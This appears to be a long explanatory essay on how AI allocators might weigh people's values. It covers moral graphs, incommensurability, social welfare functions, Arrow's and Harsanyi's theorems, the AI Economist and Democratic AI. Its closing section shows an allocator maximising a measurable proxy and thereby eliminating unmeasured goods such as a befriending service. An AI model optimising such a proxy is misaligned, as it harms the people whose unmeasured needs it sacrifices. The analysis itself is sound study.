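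Edelman and colleagues think preferences are inadequate because they leave out people's reasons. Writing values down in ordinary language is also inadequate, because it can leave them too vague. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Edelman and colleagues want thick models of value, which give values a definite structure and record how each value connects to reasons and to other values. They admit the approach is still mostly theoretical.

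The most developed example is in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). It defines a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice, leaving out whatever is only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to meet an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the quiet belongs to a value, because it reflects something she cares about in friendship, while being open is just a means to having dinner.

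To find such values, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three awkward questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4, then a leading language model, interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering.

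If a participant replied with a slogan, the interviewer might ask about a time she had made a similar choice, or about someone she admired, and what she or that person had paid attention to. Edelman and colleagues report that some people who first said that the Bible forbids abortion later talked about helping the girl consult mentors with more life experience. The model then wrote a "values card" with a title, a summary and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card.

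Participants then compared the cards. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If most of them said yes, the program added a link from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting network is called a moral graph. The program found the leading values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links. If one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, both judgements help D.

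About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card, and the whole process typically took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89 per cent of participants said that the process represented them well, and the same share thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that expertise rose to the top of the ranking without anyone naming experts in advance. In the abortion case, the value mentioned most often by women who had faced the decision rose as more judgements were added. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since only about 13 of 60 conversations (22 per cent) had produced this value.

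The stories are a bigger weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. A fairer test would show different participants equally persuasive stories for moves in opposite directions. The trial was also about what a chatbot should say, and participants did not have to give anything up.

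The main benefit of giving an allocator people's reasons is that it can look for options nobody has asked for. Two residents may express the same preference for a care visit, one because she is lonely and the other because she is afraid of slipping in the bath. Given these reasons, the system might offer the first a place at a lunch club and the second a grab rail, which would suit them better and cost less. The moral graph might show that privacy matters more than speed in the bathroom, but it doesn't provide the weights needed to decide how many food parcels a grab rail is worth.

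### No exact rate and no comparison

There may be no common scale for comparing the things people value. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use a tool, love a child, respect a colleague and admire a cathedral, and putting a price on all four treats them as things to use. She also thought that asking which of two goods is worth more overall often has no practical point. If a woman's mother falls ill on the day of a friend's wedding, the woman has to work out what she owes each of them, and putting a value on weddings would not help her do that.

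Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Ruth Chang, who edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), argued that such goods may still be comparable. No unit measures the creativity of both sculptors and composers, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argued that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She called this being "on a par". Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. If they were exactly equal, a very slightly more creative Mozart would have beaten Michelangelo, but that doesn't seem to follow. Others reply that the comparison is merely vague, or that in such close cases the two can't be compared.

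The council can make many of these decisions without settling the dispute. Suppose it thinks a visit could reasonably be worth anywhere from two to three parcels. A charity then offers parcels in exchange for 100 of the council's visits, which are worth between 200 and 300 parcels. The council should accept 400 parcels and refuse 150, because those answers are right for every value in the range. If the charity offers 250, the council has no clear answer, and adding five parcels to the offer would not give it one.

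So a computer can reject every bad offer and pass the close ones to people, even without an exact rate. It is hard to believe that visits and parcels cannot be compared at all, because then the council would have no basis for deciding even if the charity offered a million parcels for one visit.

The claim that some values can't be compared is easier to believe about friendship and money. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that refusing to put a price on a friend is part of being a friend. An allocator can respect this with a constraint that certain goods are never traded.

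Chang's *All Things Considered* (2004) suggests that people settle some close conflicts between values by finding a more comprehensive value that contains both. Klingefjord and colleagues borrowed this idea for their links. For example, honesty and tact can conflict, but someone who thinks about respect for the listener may see when each should come first. The program left out the conflicts that participants in the trial could not reconcile, about 4 per cent of the total. A chatbot can use its discretion in those cases, but a council with £50,000 to spend still has to choose what to fund.

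### Benanav's boards and Morozov's reply

In Aaron Benanav's multi-criterial economy, elected bodies decide the close cases. He treats goods such as ecological sustainability, free time, care and the quality of work as separate aims that no single index can combine. As The Ideas Letter describes it, people would receive credits they could spend on their own consumption but not trade. Firms would use a separate currency of points, good only for production and investment. A firm therefore couldn't turn its success into personal wealth or control over the next round of investment.

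Investment Boards would hand out the points. Benanav explains in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that their members would be technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. Firms would propose projects, and the boards would compare what each would improve and at what cost, without expecting a financial return. A public system of data and models, the Data Matrix, would show the trade-offs. It might calculate how many homes the country could build if it also cut emissions quickly and shortened the working week. This is the most natural job for an AI system in the scheme, since the system would work out the consequences of each set of goals and people would choose among them.

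Evgeny Morozov's main objection is that people form their values while making and using things, whereas in Benanav's scheme they form values elsewhere and then apply them to production. Talking to chatbots became part of everyday life without a vote, and teachers are working out what they think counts as cheating while their students use them, so no assembly could have given a board the right criterion beforehand. Morozov would rather fund many experiments, such as a city's own AI models for its schools and clinics, and let people change or abandon them.

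Benanav replies that his boards do not start with a finished list of weights. In a passage quoted in The Ideas Letter, he says that a criterion gets its practical meaning afterwards, through decisions about which projects to fund and on what scale. On this account, "care" means little until a board has chosen between, for example, a nursing home and a home-visit service.

Morozov replied in The Ideas Letter that this shows how funding reveals priorities but not how work changes them. He also noted that Benanav's firms must stay within real budgets or face receivership. They would therefore have to pursue care and sustainability efficiently, and efficiency would still take priority over those aims.

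The first point identifies a real gap, although a fairly ordinary change might fill it. If carers could put a new criterion on a board's agenda after learning something on their rounds, production would also shape values. The point about efficiency is weaker. When a carer wastes an hour, some resident goes without that hour of care, so anyone who values care has a reason to value efficiency. Morozov's own proposal also needs something like a board, because somebody has to decide which experiment gets the computers when two need the same ones.

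### Paying suppliers for benefit

In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (June 2025), Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord also propose a way to bring richer values into markets without a central board. They think suppliers get paid for the wrong things, such as hours, subscriptions or time spent on an app, because measuring whether customers are better off has always cost too much. An AI system could interview customers cheaply and bargain for thousands of them at once, giving a large company a reason to negotiate.

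In their car repair example, the intermediary asks drivers what they want from a repair, groups those with similar needs and invites garages to bid. Each bid has a floor and a ceiling price. The intermediary later checks how well the repair turned out and pays the garage accordingly. It can also finance or insure garages while they wait for payment.

Suppose a contract pays a garage £400 if the car runs for six months after the repair and £200 if it doesn't. A garage whose repairs last that long nine times in ten can expect £380 on average, while one whose repairs last half the time can expect £300. If both could take a fixed price of £330 instead, only the better garage would prefer the riskier contract. Drivers can therefore learn something from the bids about quality they cannot see.

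Such contracts already exist where the outcome is easy to check. Airlines pay for engine maintenance by the hour flown, and *Meaning Economy Proposal* gives the example of health insurers that pay hospitals for keeping a population healthy. Edelman and Klingefjord want to extend them to friendship, meaningful work and AI assistants that help people flourish.

The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody has to turn flourishing into criteria that a system can check. Payments would then follow the system's definition of benefit, which at best approximates what a person could say about her own good. This gap matters little for a car, which either runs or doesn't. But if a home-care company were paid by how well its clients flourish, a definition that few clients would ever read would determine which of them got attention and what kind.

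Measurement is a problem even when everyone agrees on the definition. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which favours paying for AI by results, warns that AI often does the evaluation, which is generally noisy and costly. A care company could also raise its income by lowering what residents hope for, as the council's system did. Edelman and Klingefjord recognise that suppliers would try to cheat, and mention garages that bribe customers for good reviews. But it is harder to detect that a resident has stopped hoping for a bath than to detect a bribe.

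Under the proposal's safeguards, intermediaries should be audited non-profits that publish their methods and compete for users. The Cosmos Institute doubts that choosing between rival theories of one's own good is better than choosing between rival products. The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, since people who use free apps already live with a measure of success they did not choose, usually their own attention. Intermediaries look most promising where users can state the outcome they want and check it, as drivers can with a car.

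Edelman and Klingefjord planned a first trial with 200 people, in which an intermediary would match participants with social events and pay the organisers. One planned measure of success was how satisfied participants were with their matches, compared with what they would have done on their own. In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was still looking for testers.

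## Whose preferences count and how they are combined

Even with a perfect measure of how well each person is doing, an AI allocator would need a list of whom to include and a rule for combining their scores. The choice of either can change which plan ranks highest.

### Who is on the list

Suppose a water company asks an AI allocator what to do with some spare groundwater. The company could sell it to a bottling plant, let households use it on their gardens, fill a public paddling pool, leave it underground for later, or pump it into a stream that is drying out. The table shows invented scores for what each group would gain from each use, and how the totals change as more groups are counted.

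| Whose gains count | Bottling plant | Gardens | Paddling pool | Leave underground | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | 40 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners and customers | 40 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| The above and all other residents | 40 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| The above and people not yet born | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 25 |
| The above and animals | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 |

The best use changes with every addition. Counting children also affects the result, since they account for 30 of the pool's 65 points. If only adults counted, the pool would score 35 and the gardens would still be the best use.

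People not yet born are hard to include because nobody knows how many there will be or what they will want, and the plan itself may affect both. The company could also decide to count their gains at half their value. Leaving the water underground would then score 50 instead of 80, and if animals didn't count, the pool would again score highest.

Having interests that count is different from having a say in the decision. A toddler's enjoyment of the pool can count without giving her a vote, and so can the interests of the fish in the stream. A judge who settles a dispute over the water has the authority to decide, but her own wish for a green lawn should count for nothing.

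An allocator that learns only from votes or purchases merges the question of whose preferences count with the question of how to combine them. Children, future people and animals then count only as much as voters or shoppers care about them. A parent, an official or an ecologist could speak for them instead, but these representatives are hard to check, because animals and future people cannot correct them.

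Researchers who train an allocator on human preferences must decide which groups to sample and how to combine what they learn, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI systems that design economic rules. In practice, the sample is often whoever signed up on a website that pays people to take part in studies.

### Three plans for two people

The council's budget for food parcels and care visits shows how much the combining rule matters. The widow needs help with bathing, and her neighbour has no food. Suppose three plans would give them the following scores for how well each person is doing.

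| Plan | Neighbour | Widow | Sum | Product | Score of the worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly parcels | 100 | 20 | 120 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Mixture | 70 | 40 | 110 | 2,800 | 40 |
| Mostly visits | 50 | 45 | 95 | 2,250 | 45 |

Each of the last three columns is a social welfare function. The sum, which utilitarians favour, is highest for the plan with mostly parcels. The product is highest for the mixture, because it is low for any plan that leaves either person with very little. Under the worst-off rule, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the plan with mostly visits is best, although it gives the neighbour 20 points less than the mixture does and the widow only 5 more.

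A single number can move an allocator from one rule to another. A common formula gives each plan the score

*W* = Σ *u*^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where *u* is a person's score, Σ means adding up over everyone, and ρ (rho) measures how much society dislikes inequality. At ρ = 0 the formula is the plain sum. Near 1, where a logarithm replaces the fraction, it ranks plans as the product does, and as ρ grows it approaches the worst-off rule. In this example mostly parcels wins at 0.3, the mixture wins at 0.4 and still wins at 4, and mostly visits wins at 5.

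This is one of the four numbers Parson would let a legislature set for Max. A legislature that can't agree on an exact number might still agree that it lies between 0.4 and 4, which would be enough here.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding or comparing these scores assumes that a point means the same for both people. Suppose the widow filled in a different questionnaire, which triples her scores to 60, 120 and 135. Her life under each plan is unchanged, but the mixture now has the highest sum, with 190 points against 160 for mostly parcels and 185 for mostly visits. The worst-off rule also switches to the mixture, because the neighbour, with 50 points, is now the worse off under mostly visits. The mixture still has the highest product, since tripling the widow's scores triples every product.

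Anyone who uses the sum or the worst-off rule therefore has to decide how the widow's points compare with her neighbour's. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't avoid this, because it assumes that the gap between the worst and best plan matters equally to everyone. A man who mildly prefers one brand of soup would then count as much as a man who may go hungry.

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that evidence could settle comparisons of how much satisfaction different people get. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he recalled a story about an Indian official who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as a nearby untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but could think of no scientific way to prove him wrong. Robbins was willing to treat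 people as equally capable of satisfaction, but said his reason was ethical.

This is a good reason to doubt that brain scans or better surveys could produce the exchange rate by themselves. Even if a scanner showed more activity in the widow's brain than in her neighbour's, somebody would still have to decide how much wellbeing the difference represents.

Robbins's doubt matters less when the comparison is easy. A nurse has good reason to go to a screaming patient before one who wants another pillow. Even the council needs only a rough rate between the widow's points and her neighbour's, as it did between visits and parcels. If each of the widow's original points is worth *k* of her neighbour's, the mixture has the highest total whenever *k* is between 1.5 and 4.

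### Arrow's theorem

An allocator could try to avoid comparing people by using only their rankings. Suppose three residents rank parcels, visits and heating as follows:

- parcels, visits, heating
- visits, heating, parcels
- heating, parcels, visits

Two of the three prefer parcels to visits, two prefer visits to heating, and two prefer heating to parcels, so the majority preferences are circular. If a program compares parcels with visits and then compares the winner with heating, it chooses heating. If it compares visits with heating first and then compares the winner with parcels, it chooses parcels. A programmer could decide the result without noticing, simply by choosing the order of the comparisons.

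The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which in plain words are:

- The rule can handle any rankings that people might have.
- It always ranks the options from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never in a cycle.
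- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions.

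Scoring rules, for example, break the last one. Suppose five residents give 2 points to their favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three of them rank parcels first, then visits, then heating. The other two rank visits first, then heating, then parcels. Visits win with 7 points to 6 for parcels. Now suppose those two residents move heating to the bottom. Parcels win by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed whether they prefer parcels or visits. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result by adding one that has no chance of winning.

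Sometimes the council can safely drop the condition that the rule must handle any set of rankings. If the only question is how many visits to buy, each resident may have a favourite number and like a plan less the further it is from that number. Majority votes then cannot cycle, and the middle resident's favourite number wins. This is less likely to work for an AI planner that has to choose among thousands of goods at once.

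Arrow used only rankings because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape the theorem if nobody can compare those strengths between people. The product rule escapes the theorem because it also uses a fixed zero point for each person.

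The theorem is about which rules exist, so a faster computer cannot get around it. A town meeting ranking the same options from the same information faces the same conflict. The theorem does not rule out AI planning or imply that every rule is equally bad.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi recalled that the economist Abram Bergson had let people choose whatever social welfare function fitted their ethical or political values. Harsanyi argued that a few assumptions about risk leave only one kind of function, a weighted sum of individuals' utilities.

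His theorem uses scores based on gambles. For the widow, daily visits might score 1 and no visits 0. If she thinks one visit a week is exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of daily visits and a 60 per cent chance of none, one visit a week scores 0.4. In expected utility theory, the value of any gamble is the sum of its outcomes' scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's evaluation of gambles follows this theory, and that the overall moral evaluation does too. He linked the two with a further assumption, now called ex-ante Pareto. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

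Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum from these assumptions with very little mathematics. Applied to the widow and her neighbour, their argument starts with two ways of using a coin. In the shared gamble, heads gives him parcels and her visits, while tails gives them nothing. In the split gamble, heads gives only him parcels and tails gives only her visits. Each has a 50 per cent chance in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall:

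½ × value of both + ½ × value of neither = ½ × value of only his + ½ × value of only hers

If helping neither has a value of 0, doubling both sides shows that the value of helping both is the value of helping only him plus the value of helping only her. When only one person is affected, the overall value must follow that person's own score, multiplied by some weight. The result for any number of people, as Mongin (1994) writes it, is

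*u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* + *b*

where *uᵢ* is each person's score, *aᵢ* is that person's weight, and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Someone who cares about equality may object to the first step, because the split gamble always serves one person and leaves the other with nothing, whereas the shared gamble always treats them alike. Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If the council has only one visit to give and two people need it equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but expected utility theory counts the coin toss as no better.

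A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The post argues that designers should leave out a separate term for equality, because the theorem's assumptions are more trustworthy than the intuition behind such a term. But anyone who finds Diamond's coin more convincing than the assumption it conflicts with can draw the opposite conclusion. Even without that term, maximizing the sum will send a parcel to a hungry person whenever it would do him more good than it would do someone else.

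The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight to give each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so one can build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum. But one must still decide whether to triple the widow's scores.

These scores also may not measure wellbeing at all. If the widow hates gambling, she will take one certain visit over a good chance of daily visits. Her choice raises the visit's score, although the visit does her no more good. For this sort of reason, Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend their relevance by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that are certain can extend to gambles in the way Harsanyi requires. However, their result is still a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

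If the designers of an AI allocator accept the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, they should use a weighted sum of individual utilities, and they will need an ethical argument for the weights.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a planner that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy. The workers are programs that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

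The workers and the planner both learned by reinforcement. The workers tried to get as much income as they could for as little labour, while the planner tried to raise a social welfare function. In one version, that function was equality multiplied by productivity, which is total output. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and falls towards 0 as one worker takes them all. An economy with an output of 100 and equality of 0.6 scores 60, the same as one with an output of 150 and equality of 0.4.

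In a simple economy where each worker makes a single choice, the planner learned roughly the tax rates that the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived from theory. In the more complex simulation with four workers, it beat Saez's formula by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. An April 2020 version of *The AI Economist* reported a gain of 16 per cent. A fuller preprint by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also reports a gain of 8.6 per cent with ten workers.

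High earners learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, which put more of their income in low-rate brackets. The planner still did better than Saez's formula, partly because the formula assumes that workers don't affect one another. But in the simulation, when a high tax led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, the poorer workers who sold them lost income.

Zheng and colleagues chose the goal, equality times productivity. They also tried a sum that gives low earners more weight, and this changed which existing tax system scored better. Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the weighted sum, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. The workers and the trees were the same in both cases, so the rankings differed because of the welfare function.

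The AI Economist sets only taxes and leaves workers to trade at prices they set themselves, so it is much more like a finance ministry than like Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère's case against AI planning, nevertheless cites it alongside Parson's Max as an example of the old hope of managing the economy, now with modern tools.

Its results also did not offer a policy that governments could adopt. Tacchetti and colleagues note that its tax rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, which few voters would accept. Zheng and colleagues themselves said that the results were not ready for real policy.

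*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple workers with up to 100 characters played by a small language model. Each had an age, a job, views about tax, and skills based on US census data. One was an entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success. Another copy of the model set the taxes, and its choices achieved about 90 per cent of the best attainable welfare score when tax years were long enough for workers to adapt.

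The researchers again wrote the welfare function, which weights each worker by one divided by income, so someone earning $20,000 counts five times as much as someone earning $100,000. In one version, the workers could vote to replace the planner with a challenger. These voters were characters the researchers had described to a language model, so their votes did not represent the consent of real people.

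### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid choosing a welfare function for everyone, so they let real people vote and trained an allocator to win as many votes as possible.

Groups of four people played an investment game online for money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal smaller amounts, except in some groups where all four received 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them.

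Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others have 4 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The researchers compared the AI system's rule with three others:

- An egalitarian rule gives everyone 6.8 coins.
- A libertarian rule pays people according to what they put in, so the rich player gets 8 and the others 6.4 each.
- A liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their own coins they put in, so the rich player gets about 3.9 and the others about 7.8 each.

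The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for how much they contribute relative to what they have, but here the rich player gets back less than she put in. If she stops contributing, everybody has less to share.

Training an allocator on thousands of live games would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained the allocator to win these virtual players' votes. The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarianism, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins.

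New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again. The AI system's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against the egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when the three poorer players had only 2 coins each. It got 62 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

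In another test, the researchers trained a rule on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. That rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. It lost to the original rule, with 43 per cent of the votes, because the rich player soon stopped contributing and the poorer players suffered too.

The players chose between rules, but Koster and colleagues chose the game, the electorate, the number of rich and poor players, and the goal of winning votes. With three poor players for every rich one, a rule that favours the poor has an advantage in the vote. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could let a majority override a minority, and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. The virtual players voted according to their payouts relative to the coins they started with. This assumption predicted real votes well in this game, but it would not account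 for a voter who cared about the principle.

In later work that Tacchetti and colleagues review, researchers started with a random rule and improved it over about seven rounds of human voting. The resulting rule was again more popular than strong rules that people had designed. With this method, researchers don't design rival rules to train against, but they still decide who votes and on what.

### One society, several value systems

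A vote picks a winner but can hide how the losers' values differ. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) tried to learn several sets of values from one population. They used answers from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times, and modelled the choices using weights on time, cost and comfort.

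With a single set of weights for everyone, nearly all of it on comfort, the program matched 80.7 per cent of choices on average. With three sets, one for each group of travellers, it matched 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. Business travellers were more common in the group that cared about time, although the program had not used trip purpose to form the groups.

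An improvement of four percentage points is small, but it matters to the 38 travellers whom a railway planned around the single set would have helped very little. The emphasis on comfort may be partly an artefact, because the researchers let the program decide which route was more comfortable in 28 per cent of the comparisons. They also chose the three values, so the results could not show that a traveller had picked a route for its view of the lake.

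Knowing that some passengers prefer cheap slow trains and others prefer expensive fast ones helps a railway that can run both. If it has only one track and one slot left, it still has to choose between the two groups.

### What people would agree to

Contractualists approach that choice by asking what the people affected would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a standard for AI systems. In this account, people join an agreement because each expects to do better than they would without it, and nobody has deceived, manipulated or coerced them. The aim is to stop one party from imposing its values on the rest.

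One way to combine people's preferences is the product rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Under this rule, the ideal agreement is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains, where each person's gain is measured from what they would have without an agreement.

Working this out for every decision would take too long, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use shortcuts and choose among them by weighing accuracy against the time and effort each takes. For a new and important question, a system might convene a citizens' assembly. For a less important one, it might simulate the bargain or consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. For a routine case, it could apply a rule people had already agreed on. A council, for example, might use a standing rule to allocate this week's parcels and hold an assembly before closing a day centre.

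The product rule has the advantage of being independent of scale, but its result depends heavily on the starting point, meaning what each person would have without an agreement. In the council example, the mixture wins if both people would otherwise have 0. Suppose instead that the neighbour has a generous brother and would have 45 without an agreement. His gains from mostly parcels, the mixture and mostly visits are then 55, 25 and 5. The products become 1,100, 1,000 and 225, so mostly parcels wins. If the widow could get 38 on her own and the neighbour would have 0, she would refuse mostly parcels, and mostly visits would beat the mixture by 350 to 140.

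The rule thus favours whoever can more easily walk away. That describes real bargaining quite well, but is a doubtful standard of fairness when people's alternatives depend on luck or inherited money. Ruling out coercion doesn't fix this, because coercion didn't make the widow poor. An allocator could start from equal shares instead, as in Dworkin's clamshell auction, but somebody would have to justify that starting point before the bargaining began.

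A simulated agreement also isn't consent. A prediction that the widow would accept the mixture is a reason to offer it to her, but she has not accepted anything. Babies, animals and people not yet born cannot accept, and they have nothing to bargain with. Levine and colleagues' formula includes everyone affected, but this protects those who can't bargain only if somebody lists them and estimates their gains honestly.

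### Consent, appeal and a way out

Suppose an allocator has a defensible list, scale and rule, and calculates that the widow's visits should go to somebody else. Its answer is correct only if we accept those three choices, and Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems show that reasonable people can choose differently. The council therefore needs a fair way to make the choices, and residents need a reason to accept the result even when they would have chosen differently.

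Requiring unanimous consent is too strict, since one resident could then block every plan. Elected councillors could instead adopt the rule publicly for a limited time, with protections that a majority cannot vote away. Koster and colleagues similarly said their results did not support "AI government", and wanted elected people to stay in charge of implementing any policy. Tacchetti and colleagues add that a system trained only on votes misses much of what makes democracy work, including debate, institutions and representatives who lead.

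People can properly consent to a rule only if they can understand it. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave their allocator no memory of earlier rounds, which kept its rule simple enough to describe. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the tax rates their planner had learned. They also warned that somebody could use a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI system's results. A voter who cannot follow the rule would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

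A right of appeal deals with mistakes about particular people. For example, the file of a widow denied help with washing may say that her daughter lives nearby when the daughter has moved to Canada. The widow might also accept the facts but argue that the rule should never leave anybody unable to wash. A clerk could correct the file, but only somebody with power over the rule could respond to her objection to it. Her appeal would achieve little if the same program processed it with the same weights.

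Being able to refuse an allocation protects even people who never do so. If the widow can turn down the council's help and arrange care elsewhere, the council has a reason to offer her something better. But letting people leave can also undo a fair rule. In Koster and colleagues' game, the rich players stopped contributing and the poorer ones lost as well. A council can avoid this by letting residents refuse its visits while still requiring them to pay their taxes.

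That is harder when an AI plans a whole economy, because it may be the only supplier. Parson's Max and Samothrakis's planner would still let people partly opt out, since both leave them some free choice of what to buy.

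## What happens when the objective leaves something out

Even if the residents agree on whom to count and how to combine their scores, the formula may leave out something they care about, because nobody thought of it or nobody could measure it. The allocator then pursues a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, much as a school may pursue exam results as a stand-in for education. It often uses up whatever the formula omits, which is worse than ignoring it.

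### Twelve workers and three services

A council has 12 workers to divide among care visits, food parcels and a befriending service that keeps lonely residents company. Call the number of workers on each service *a*, *b* and *c*, and suppose that the true value of a plan is

√*a* + √*b* + √*c*

Because of the square roots, each extra worker on a service adds less than the one before. The first adds 1 point, and the fourth adds 0.27. The council can count visits and parcels but cannot measure company, so its proxy is √*a* + √*b*. The table shows what happens as an allocator raises the proxy, with some workers splitting their time.

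| Care visits | Food parcels | Befriending | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The allocator closes the befriending service, without being instructed to, because a worker who keeps people company could raise the measured score by doing something else. Moving the first worker reduces true value by only about 0.03 points, but moving the last reduces it by 0.79, even though the council sees the measured score rise at every step.

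A trial might not reveal the problem. If 8 workers had started in befriending and 2 in each of the other services, true value would have begun at 5.66 and risen to 6 before falling to 4.90. A council that checked the results halfway through would have concluded that its proxy worked well.

### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave an early general proof that this happens. Their model makes four main assumptions:

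- People value a fixed list of things, and more of any of them is better.
- Everything on the list uses limited resources, so at some point more of one thing means less of another.
- The proxy counts only some of the list and rises with each thing it counts.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close to the maximum as it can.

If the system settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were above that level, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to make more of something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the system would not yet have settled.

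The lowest possible level isn't always a disaster. In the council's case it is zero befriending workers, and true value is still 4.90. The loss becomes unlimited when an omitted good can keep getting worse while the gains from everything else run out. More exactly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or make the world bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, for any level of true value, however terrible, an omitted good with a low enough floor would drag true value below that level as it fell towards the floor. Diminishing returns are often enough to meet the condition.

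The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has an example that makes this easier to see. True value is happiness plus beauty, and resources limit the two so that

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

Resources are limited and each extra unit of happiness takes twice as much as the last, so happiness can never exceed about 4.32. Suppose true value is happiness plus beauty, the world starts with 3 units of each, and the proxy includes only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness rises to 4.25 and true value drops from 6 to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness would gain less than 0.1 more, and true value would drop to about −96.

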